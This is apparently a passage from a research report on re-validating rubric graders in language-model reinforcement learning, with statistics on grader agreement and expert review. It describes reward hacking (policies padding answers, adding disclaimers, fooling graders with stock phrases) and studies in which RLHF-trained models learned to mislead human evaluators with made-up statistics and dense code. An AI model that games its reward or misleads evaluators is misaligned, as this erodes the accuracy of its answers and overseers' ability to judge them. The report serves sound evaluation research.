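How soon the policy started exploiting the bonus depended on how the feature related to good work. To measure this relationship over the first 60 steps, the team divided the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones, so a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

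| Instruction following: odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | HealthBench: odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 478 | 0.57 | 460 |
| 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.09 | 116 | 1.02 | 68 |

A feature that often appears in good answers gets reinforced along with them, so the policy reaches the bonus sooner. The starting points depend on thresholds for the size of the gap and the feature's frequency in high-scoring answers. The team tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. With other pairs, the starting point in one run moved by as much as 142 steps. A re-validation that stopped at step 100 would have missed most of these failures.

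In CHERRL, the difference between the two scores is always exactly half the share of answers that contain the feature. It therefore tracks the planted bias perfectly but does not reveal any bias that Qwen3.5-27B already had, because that bias affects both scores equally. Comparison with a reference panel also misses any errors that the panel shares with the training grader.

### References that don't depend on another model's opinion

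On some tasks, a program can determine whether the model succeeded. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that operate a computer through its screen, and a program checks afterwards whether the right file or setting has changed. The paper's grader works somewhat like a rubric grader, in that it writes three to five success criteria for the task and marks each one. It can also send a second model to inspect the computer for missing evidence.

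The team compared an off-the-shelf grader with the same model after training for this job. On a fixed set of 414 attempts by various policies, the trained grader agreed with the program 82.0% of the time and the off-the-shelf one 73.7%. When each grader was used to train a policy, the figures were 81.4% and 77.8%. The trained grader's advantage shrank from 8.3 points on the fixed set to 3.6 during policy training, so the fixed set poorly predicted how much better it would be in use. The change has several possible causes, because the tasks differed and each grader marked the policy it was training.

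The advantage was 4.2 points in the first half of training and 3.2 in the second. That comparison can't show whether either grader became less accurate, since both could have improved or declined together.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He and colleagues, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi include in their survey, reports a steeper change. The policy earned reward for matching the most common answer among its own samples. In one run, the accuracy of that reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Unlike a fixed rubric grader, this reward used a standard that changed with the policy.

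Other results in the survey are closer to the case of a fixed grader. Gupta and Joshi cite *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025), which found that a reward model trained beforehand to judge reasoning steps loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang and colleagues, 2026), the reward from a fine-tuned language model that checked mathematical answers diverged from the true reward near step 450. The fall in specificity from 68% to 17%, discussed earlier, comes from *Variation in Verification* (2026), which compares different models rather than checkpoints of one policy.

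### Whether a panel can stand in for experts

The series from rubric training are only as reliable as their reference graders. In the expert test mentioned in the first section, Mahmoud and colleagues scored each grader separately (macro-F1 out of 100, from about 3,200 expert verdicts per field).

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
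| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members match the experts better than GPT-4o-mini does, which supports using them to study that weak grader. They are at most about a point better than GPT-OSS-120B at matching the experts, so the expert data give little reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B when it rejects 15–28% of that grader's new passes. Those rates could reflect errors by GPT-OSS-120B, errors by the panel, or criteria that can be read in two ways.

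Combining the three models also brought no gain over using one. If each model were right on 80% of the criteria that experts pass and 80% of those they fail, with independent errors, all three would reject only 51% of the criteria that experts fail. With half the criteria met, unanimous rejection would then score about 74 and a majority vote about 90. Unanimous rejection actually scored almost the same as a single model, so the three must reject largely the same criteria. A separate test on the untrained policy's answers supports this, as each model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria.

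When all three models on the panel disagree with the experts about a criterion, the models may share an error or the experts may have made a mistake. Having several experts mark the same criteria would help to distinguish these cases.

Other evidence makes shared errors plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which found that the errors of nine frontier models were so correlated that the models were worth about two independent votes. With equally correlated votes, the usual formula for the effective number is

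n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of graders and ρ the correlation between their errors. Two effective votes from nine graders implies a ρ of about 0.44. By the same formula, three graders would be worth 1.6 votes, and no number of additional graders would bring the total above 2.3. This is in line with Yue and Vance's result that a majority vote of five models still rejected most of a category of correct answers.

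Graders from different developers can also wrongly accept the same non-answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also in the survey, found that replacing an answer with a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase produced average false-positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. These are older models, and GPT-4o's lower rate suggests that the weakness varies a great deal.

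A policy may learn to mislead a reference grader that it never trained against. Gupta and Joshi describe a case from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) in which policies trained with graders that wrote out their reasoning produced answers that also fooled the study's stronger reference model. Comparing the two graders' scores would miss this, because both would rise together. A widening gap between the scores is good evidence that at least one grader's errors are changing, but a stable gap is much weaker evidence that the training grader is still accurate.

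Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as a conservative lower bound because a criterion counts only if all three panel members reject it. This holds for rejections by the panel but may not hold for rejections by experts, who might accept some criteria that all three models reject. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* found models stricter than experts on individual criteria.

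The expert test also used answers by GPT-4 models rather than by the policies. By the end of training with the weak grader, the policies' answers had become 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science. The panel's accuracy on answers like those is unknown. A reference panel therefore needs the same re-validation as the training grader, with experts checking some of its verdicts on answers from early and late checkpoints.

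Those verdicts must include criteria on which the panel and the training grader agree. Suppose the training grader passes 1,000 criteria at a late checkpoint, and the panel rejects 300 of them. Experts reject 240 of those 300 (80%) and 105 of the 700 that the panel accepted (15%). The training grader has therefore made 345 false positives, more than the 300 the panel counted. Experts who graded only the 300 disputed criteria would find 240 false positives and conclude that the panel had overcounted.

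## Answers that satisfy the rubric and are still worse

Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish baby has ten criteria of equal weight. The untrained policy's answer meets five of them. A later checkpoint's answer meets eight, but it also recommends a wrong dose of a medicine that no criterion mentions. A pediatrician agrees with the grader's verdict on every criterion for both answers, but would rather the parent read the first one. The reward still rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and raw agreement, kappa and Youden's J are perfect at both checkpoints.

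An overall judgment of the answer, made without the rubric, can reveal this problem, whereas criterion-level agreement can't because it covers only what the rubric lists. Essay markers have long worked this way. The marking instructions reproduced in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) define holistic scoring as the overall impression from a single reading, and state that no list of features can describe every response perfectly.

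Validations of rubric graders often don't check whether the rubrics left anything out. For example, HealthBench tested its grader against the physician marks that Borgohain and Mariathas reanalyzed. The physicians judged only whether answers met individual criteria, so the test could not show what the rubrics had missed.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

For the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models, rather than experts, compare the trained and untrained policies on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. On 432 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie. The panel favored the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained policy without it on 304 of these, and did the reverse on 8.

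For the rubric-free comparison, each model read the two answers in both orders and rated them from 1 to 7. The last column shows the same comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
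| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Errors by the training grader can't explain the reversal, because the panel itself found that the trained policy met more of the criteria. The same three models made both sets of judgments, so the difference comes from what they were judging.

Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, which might explain why the rubric favored the trained policy less often there. The rubric-free ratings also dropped less on HealthBench, but the rubrics can't explain that, because the same policy answered both sets of prompts and the judges giving those ratings saw no rubric. A likelier reason is that training lengthened the answers to HealthBench prompts by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the study's own prompts.

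### What rubrics reward and what they leave out

To find out why the two judgments differed, the team had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a writing style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

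This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead.

Training improved answers on presence criteria, which were mostly what the rubrics rewarded. The share of these criteria that the panel marked as met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for fault criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

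The explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with more fault criteria, which would be the obvious test. Fault criteria are also harder to apply. A grader can check that an answer states a dose just by finding it, but needs medical knowledge to check that the answer contains no errors.

### When other points make up for the one that matters

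*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal but attributes it mostly to the way rewards add up criteria. Its team trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps, with no KL penalty in the main runs, and scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each specific conversation, and appropriateness is the score on the physician-written criteria that HealthBench reuses across conversations, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The team used neither set of criteria in training.

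Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

Physicians wrote the criteria, but the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them, and no clinician read the trained model's answers. On HealthBench's physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It was weakest on the complex responses theme (0.45 against 0.57), which is a concern because training made the answers four times as long. Appropriateness also fell when two other models graded the answers, by 19 points with one and 8 with the other, so the direction of the change seems more reliable than its size.

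The trained policy answered the prompt "My baby has a fever." with 10,890 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answer as failing both criteria for the case. One criterion requires that any emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

A weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet, so a policy that misses the decisive advice can make up the points with easier material. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, and its own benchmark requires a minimum coverage instead.

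To test the incentive before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding a needless high-risk test didn't lower the reward at all, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any criterion against it.

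Their remedy is to put related criteria into groups that earn points only if the answer meets all of them. Take a group of four criteria worth one point each. Under a sum, raising the chance of meeting one criterion by 10 percentage points always adds 0.1 points on average. In the group it adds

4 × 0.1 × (probability that the answer meets the other three)

If the policy meets each of the others half the time, independently, the gain is 0.05 points. If it meets each 90% of the time, the gain is 0.29. The policy therefore earns more by completing a group than by collecting isolated points.

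| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Added up, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Added up, one criterion on appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
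| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, each with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, criterion on appropriateness added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so summing them causes part of the loss. But adding one missing criterion and keeping the sum recovered 8.2 points, which supports the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues almost as well. The team concedes that this criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Rewriting the groups and adding the criterion recovered 17.1 points, leaving more than a third of the loss unexplained.

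The reweighting result is also evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that critical advice disappeared because its reward was too small. If that were the cause, tripling its weight should have helped, unless the policy couldn't reliably give that advice in the first place.

The team also fine-tuned the model on the best of six answers by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage to about 35. The researchers conclude that the training data does harm only when it is used as an additive reward. But choosing the best of six also optimizes for rubric score, though much less strongly than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, so the harm may come as much from the strength of optimization as from the additive reward.

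### Where the effect is weak or absent

To compare domains, the team had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score answers on four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and avoids needless material. Two models also compared answers without a rubric. The percentages exclude pairs without a clear winner.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
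|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

Writing improved by every measure, and the team doesn't know why. In dialogue, both models preferred the trained policy despite its lower score.

The two models disagreed almost completely about which science answers were better. Of the trained answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% passed its own test for needless material, compared with 35–42% of the untrained answers they beat. It evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Experts could split in the same way, so researchers who ask them for an overall judgment should tell them who the answer is for and what that reader needs.

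### Do the judges simply dislike long answers?

The objection is serious because the judging instructions used by Mahmoud and colleagues ask for a conciseness rating and warn against padding, and conciseness fell most. The overall rating also tended to fall further when answers grew more. In science with the strong grader, answers grew by a factor of 1.6 and the rating fell by 0.31. In medicine with the weak grader, answers grew by a factor of 4.1 and the rating fell by 2.26. But length isn't the only influence. The rating fell by 1.65 in science with the weak grader, where answers grew by a factor of 2.4, but by only 0.95 in medicine with the strong grader, where they grew by a factor of 2.8.

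The factual correctness rating also depends on length, so the lower rating is not necessarily evidence of a separate problem. Under the instructions, an answer gets a 7 if it has no detectable errors, a 5 if it has one or two, and a 3 if it has three or four. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 contains three and gets a 3. This may be close to what happened, because answers to the same prompt that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a larger percentage of incorrect claims. The panel also marked criteria that check correctness as met slightly more often after training (39.1%, up from 36.2%).

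Those errors still matter. A patient who reads the long answer sees three false statements instead of one, along with many more true ones. Experts need to judge how to weigh the additional false statements against the additional true ones.

Halving the response limit in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also leaves it unclear whether longer answers caused the drop in appropriateness. Answers became 42% shorter and appropriateness barely changed, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The run with the strong KL penalty, whose answers were only about a third longer than the untrained model's, kept most of its appropriateness, but the team points out that it also learned much less.

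Human experts may instead favor longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 choices between pairs of answers by more than 736 clinicians and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practicing lawyers compare documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. It repeated some comparisons with the lengths reversed and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the documents intended to be better was associated with length. Neither study used answers from a policy trained against a rubric, and readers who like thorough answers may still object to extreme length, such as 10,000 characters about a fever.

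The objection is therefore partly right. The 78.4% figure comes from three models instructed to penalize padding, and experts might prefer the untrained policy much less often. The figure is still good evidence that the rubric misses things a reader could care about.

Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), a short run on instruction-following prompts raised the rubric score while answers to validation prompts became 33% shorter. Answer length probably depends more on what the criteria reward than on the use of a rubric.

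### What to ask experts for

An overall grade can't replace verdicts on individual criteria. In 5,168 of the comparisons that Elhassan and colleagues analyzed, the clinician who chose an answer had also scored both answers for safety. In 19.8% of these, the chosen answer scored no higher than the other on any safety criterion. Many of these cases may be ties between two safe answers, but we couldn't tell which ones are from the clinician's preference alone.

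Overall comparisons have practical advantages. Lawyers in *JudgmentBench* picked the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when they compared two directly, but their rubric scores ranked the pair correctly only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and rubric scoring took 4.7. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, so the rubrics often didn't capture the difference between the documents.

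Some teams already use models for a rubric-free check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) has two models rate answers against a reference answer without the training rubric. At each checkpoint in a re-validation, experts should supply the following, in this order:

1. **An overall grade**, given before they see the rubric, either for the answer alone or in comparison with the step 0 answer to the same prompt.
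2. **A note of each serious fault**, with the passage quoted. *ConRub-Med* (2026) has a sensible rule for its model judge that would suit experts too: it may count clear medical errors outside the listed criteria, but may not use uncertain ones to break a tie. Researchers can later mark which faults the rubric doesn't mention, and report them both per answer and per 100 words, so that readers can see the effect of length.
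3. **A verdict on each criterion**, for comparison with the grader's.

When experts grade an answer overall before applying the rubric, the rubric doesn't narrow what they look for, but their overall impression can influence their verdicts on its criteria. If the budget allows, different experts should give the overall grade and apply the rubric.

Suppose the reward rises and the experts agree with the grader's verdicts, but the experts' overall grade falls. If their notes describe faults that no criterion covers, the rubric needs new criteria, which developers can also add during training, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). If the verdicts show that the answers fail an important criterion but make up the points on others, the problem is how the rubric adds up the points. If neither is true, the experts may be reacting to length or style, and the researchers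 should ask them why they marked the answers down.

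## Whether experts are misled by outputs trained against a grader

This report has so far treated expert verdicts as correct, apart from occasional mistakes. That assumption may not hold if training makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. Experts will then start to accept the same wrong answers as the grader, so agreement between them will stay high even though both are wrong. Asking experts for an overall grade doesn't solve this, because an answer that misleads them about one criterion can also mislead them about its overall quality.

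### How a shared error hides

The invented example below covers 100 criteria at each checkpoint. It shows whether the answer truly meets each criterion, which real measurements usually don't. For simplicity, the grader and the expert pass every criterion that the answer meets, so their only errors are wrong passes.

| | Step 0 | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria the answers truly meet | 50 | 60 |
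| Criteria the grader passes | 60 | 80 |
| Criteria the expert passes | 55 | 78 |
| Wrong passes by the grader alone | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong passes by the expert alone | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong passes by both | 2 | 16 |
| **Agreement** | 89% | 94% |
| **Grader's specificity, against the expert** | 82% | 82% |
| **Grader's specificity, against the truth** | 80% | 50% |
| **Grader's accuracy, against the truth** | 90% | 80% |

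The true gain is 10 points, but the reward rises by 20 points and the expert's marks by 23. Compared with the expert's marks, the reward therefore seems to understate the gain slightly. The other comparisons with the expert also look reassuring, since agreement rises, specificity holds steady, and kappa goes from 0.78 to 0.82.

For any yes-or-no verdicts, the distortion is

agreement − grader's accuracy = share both get wrong − share only the expert gets wrong

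At step 0 this difference is 2 − 3, so agreement understates the grader's accuracy by 1 point. At the later checkpoint it is 16 − 2, so agreement overstates accuracy by 14 points. Expert errors that are independent of the grader's therefore make a reasonably good grader look less accurate than it is, and agreement overstates its accuracy only when experts and the grader make the same mistakes.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

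Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to win people's approval, usually through a reward model that predicts their judgments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes people worse at judging the policy's answers. They used two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already established the right answer. The team trained one policy against a reward model built to predict people's verdicts on such arguments, and another against a reward model built from users' comparisons of two models' answers on the Chatbot Arena site.

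In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. The team had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they based the reward on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest benchmark tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

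Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. The team had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Evaluators had 10 minutes per program and 3 minutes per reading question, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. They did not know which policy had produced an answer, never saw a question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

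| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human error rate | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. In the first run, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two options, although "I'm not sure" counted as a rejection.

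Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. Evaluators used their full three minutes on reading comprehension questions both before and after the policy was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three runs, so the effect doesn't come from a few easily misled evaluators.

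The evaluators' written reasons suggest how the answers misled them. The untrained reading policy's answers often contained irrelevant made-up evidence or supported both options at once, while the trained policy's answers contained plausible made-up statistics and a consistent argument for the wrong choice. The trained programming policy produced denser code with fewer helper functions, which evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

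As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger rise.

The team acknowledges that it tested only two kinds of task, evaluators of one skill level, and yes-or-no verdicts. It also compared only two points in training. Most importantly for re-validation, the evaluators were students with ten minutes, so the results may not apply to specialists who have an afternoon and access to a library.

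### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment using the published code. As in the original, the reward rose without any gain in accuracy. They also noticed that the policy had learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

The cause was in the code, which cut off the stories so early that GPT-4o rated the remaining text insufficient to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but none of the story. The policy rarely had enough of the story to work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check it, so the main thing it could reward was persuasive writing.

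Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they kept the other changes but shortened the policy's stories and hid the stories from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the gain came from access to the story.

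Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes the original team's reply. The team said that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. The critics point out that the original paper never mentions this choice.

The critics are probably right that the reading experiments are weak evidence about well-built RLHF. But they did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands for the policies the original team trained. The programming result is also more robust. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted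 for most of the effect.

The flaw they found matters for rubric training because a rubric grader often can't see the source either. It may mark "supports the recommendation with trial evidence" as met without access to the trial, so an invented trial earns the same reward as a real one. If the expert also lacks the time or access to look up the trial, the expert will agree with the grader.

### What sways a human grader

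*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used instructions to make models sound more or less assertive, then compared the errors crowdworkers reported with those experts reported. Crowdworkers underestimated how often answers were false or inconsistent, and they were less likely to spot these errors in assertive answers. Experts found fewer factual errors in more complex answers, but crowdworkers' estimates hardly varied with complexity. Expertise seems to help, but the study treated the experts' marks as correct, so it can't show how often an assertive tone misled them too.

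Length may influence specialists too. The clinicians and lawyers in the previous section tended to prefer longer documents, though this preference doesn't show whether they missed false statements.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

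Neat presentation sometimes misleads a model judge but not an expert. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes cases in which model judges gave credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments in code that would behave incorrectly when run. In one case, the judge gave 4 out of 5 and the human expert gave 2. These are selected failures, so they show that model judges and experts can disagree, but not how often they do.

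### Where the reward comes from

Whether experts are at risk depends on which mistakes the reward pays for. Wang and colleagues, whose CHERRL experiments planted biases in graders, describe a grader's score as

score = true quality + bias + random noise

An expert's mark has the same three parts. Training against the grader can raise the grader's bias term, but it raises the expert's only if the expert and the grader respond to the same features of an answer.

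| Source of the reward | What training favors | Likely result in a re-validation |
|---|---|---|
| People, or a model trained to predict their approval | Answers that persuade people | Experts may be misled even if they work carefully |
| A model grader with peculiar weaknesses | Answers that fool the grader | Experts notice, and the error shows up as disagreement |
| A model grader whose weaknesses people share | Answers that fool both | Agreement holds up while accuracy falls |

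When a model is rewarded for people's approval, misleading them can directly raise its reward. A minority of poor judges may be enough to make a model less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became substantially less honest once nearly 40% of the users giving feedback were biased. The reading experiments by Wen and colleagues are also a case of training on human approval, since both reward models had learned from human judgments.

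A rubric grader applies stated criteria rather than predicting what people would approve of, so a policy trained against it earns no extra reward for misleading an expert. Many of the exploits in earlier sections would not mislead anyone who read the answer, such as the repeated headers and placeholder lists that Yang and colleagues saw late in training, or the physics answer that included claims about its own length and compliance. In these cases, experts mark the criteria as unmet and the usual measures work.

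The main concern is that graders and experts may share weaknesses. Language models learn from human writing and often from human preferences, so a confident tone or a plausible citation could sway both. A tired expert might also make the most common types of error that Mahmoud and colleagues found in graders, such as giving credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion.

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is better evidence here than their reading experiments because its reward came from a program that ran two easy tests, not from human judgments or a model imitating them. The human evaluators had the same weakness as the reward, since they also relied on a few easy tests, and they accepted far more wrong programs after the model was trained. However, the team had designed the reward to resemble human checking. Rubric developers don't normally do that, so experts may share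 fewer of a rubric grader's weaknesses.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether solutions trained to fool a model grader also fool people. They had a large model write solutions to grade-school math problems while a much smaller one scored how likely each was to be correct. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge a solution. When the large model was rewarded for wrong solutions that the small model accepted, the contractors caught fewer of its errors in later rounds. But when the small model's score was the whole reward, the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly across rounds.

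That last setup is closer to rubric training, which doesn't reward a policy for being wrong. Both results come from a pilot study whose design the team calls potentially flawed, so they are weak evidence that outputs that fool a model grader don't necessarily fool people.

People can also judge a model's outputs less accurately when it isn't trained to persuade them. Kirchner and colleagues trained another version of their model only to reach correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. Wen and colleagues saw little of this when they rewarded correctness, perhaps because they trained for less time or on different tasks.

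### The closest study with specialists

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans using a rubric reward, with a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. Twenty-five machine learning researchers then compared plans the model wrote before and after training for 100 research goals. Three researchers judged each pair, and each had 45 minutes per pair, for a total of 225 hours allotted.

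Experts preferred the trained policy's plan in 70% of judgments. Where all three experts agreed, they preferred it 31 to 2. Their average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and the share of criteria they marked as met rose from 73.8% to 79.8%.

These results can't show whether the plans misled the researchers, because nobody carried out the plans and there is no known answer to check the researchers' judgments against. Their leniency on individual criteria, mentioned earlier, also resembles rubric graders' leniency toward answers that are merely on topic.

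The researchers noticed one weakness that the grader missed, which suggests they were not simply repeating its mistakes. The grader scored plans as becoming more efficient in cost and effort during training, but the researchers found the trained policy's plan more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored efficiency as worsening.

The experts also saw only plans from step 100. The team chose that step because the training grader's scores began to diverge from Claude Sonnet 4's at about step 120, and later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the team thinks may have misled the grader. This was a sensible way to pick a model, but the human study therefore left out the plans most likely to mislead.

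No published study seems to have used answers of known correctness to measure how often domain experts accept wrong answers from a policy trained on a rubric. The evidence that experts are misled is therefore indirect. It justifies testing the experts but not dismissing their verdicts.

### Testing the experts

The most direct test uses the method of Wen and colleagues. Each batch can include prompts whose correct answers are known from a program, a documented outcome or a later correction. Experts mark the policy's answers without seeing the correct ones, and researchers measure the share of wrong answers that the experts accept. If that share rises between checkpoints, the experts' agreement with the grader has become less trustworthy. The test's weakness is that questions with known answers may give a policy fewer ways to mislead experts than requests for open-ended advice.

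Planted errors also work for open-ended answers. Researchers change one fact in a good answer, such as a dose, and count how many experts notice. But artificial errors can be a poor guide to natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than guessing on wrong programs from their own policy. The detector used a model's internal activity rather than its answers, so experts may not show the same gap. Planted errors should still resemble those that training produces. Researchers can take errors from real late-checkpoint answers, then show some experts the original wording and others a plain restatement. If experts catch the error more often in the plain wording, the original style is misleading them.

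A test can also vary the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this to test preference models, instructing a model to rewrite an answer to add or remove vagueness or jargon. To test experts this way, one group would grade claims written in a flat tone, another would grade the same claims in an assured tone, and the test would compare how many criteria each group marks as met. Someone has to check that the rewriting left the claims unchanged.

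### Giving experts a better chance

The obvious remedies are more time and access to sources. People without a time limit did establish the right answers to the reading questions, and the reading policy learned to be accurate only after it and its reward model could see the story. But neither fact shows how much extra time helps people judge a trained policy's answers, and no one seems to have varied the time limit on the same set of answers. A re-validation could test this at little expense by having another expert re-mark a random tenth of the criteria with no time limit and with every cited source at hand. A large gap between the two sets of marks means that the ordinary marks were made too hastily to serve as a standard.

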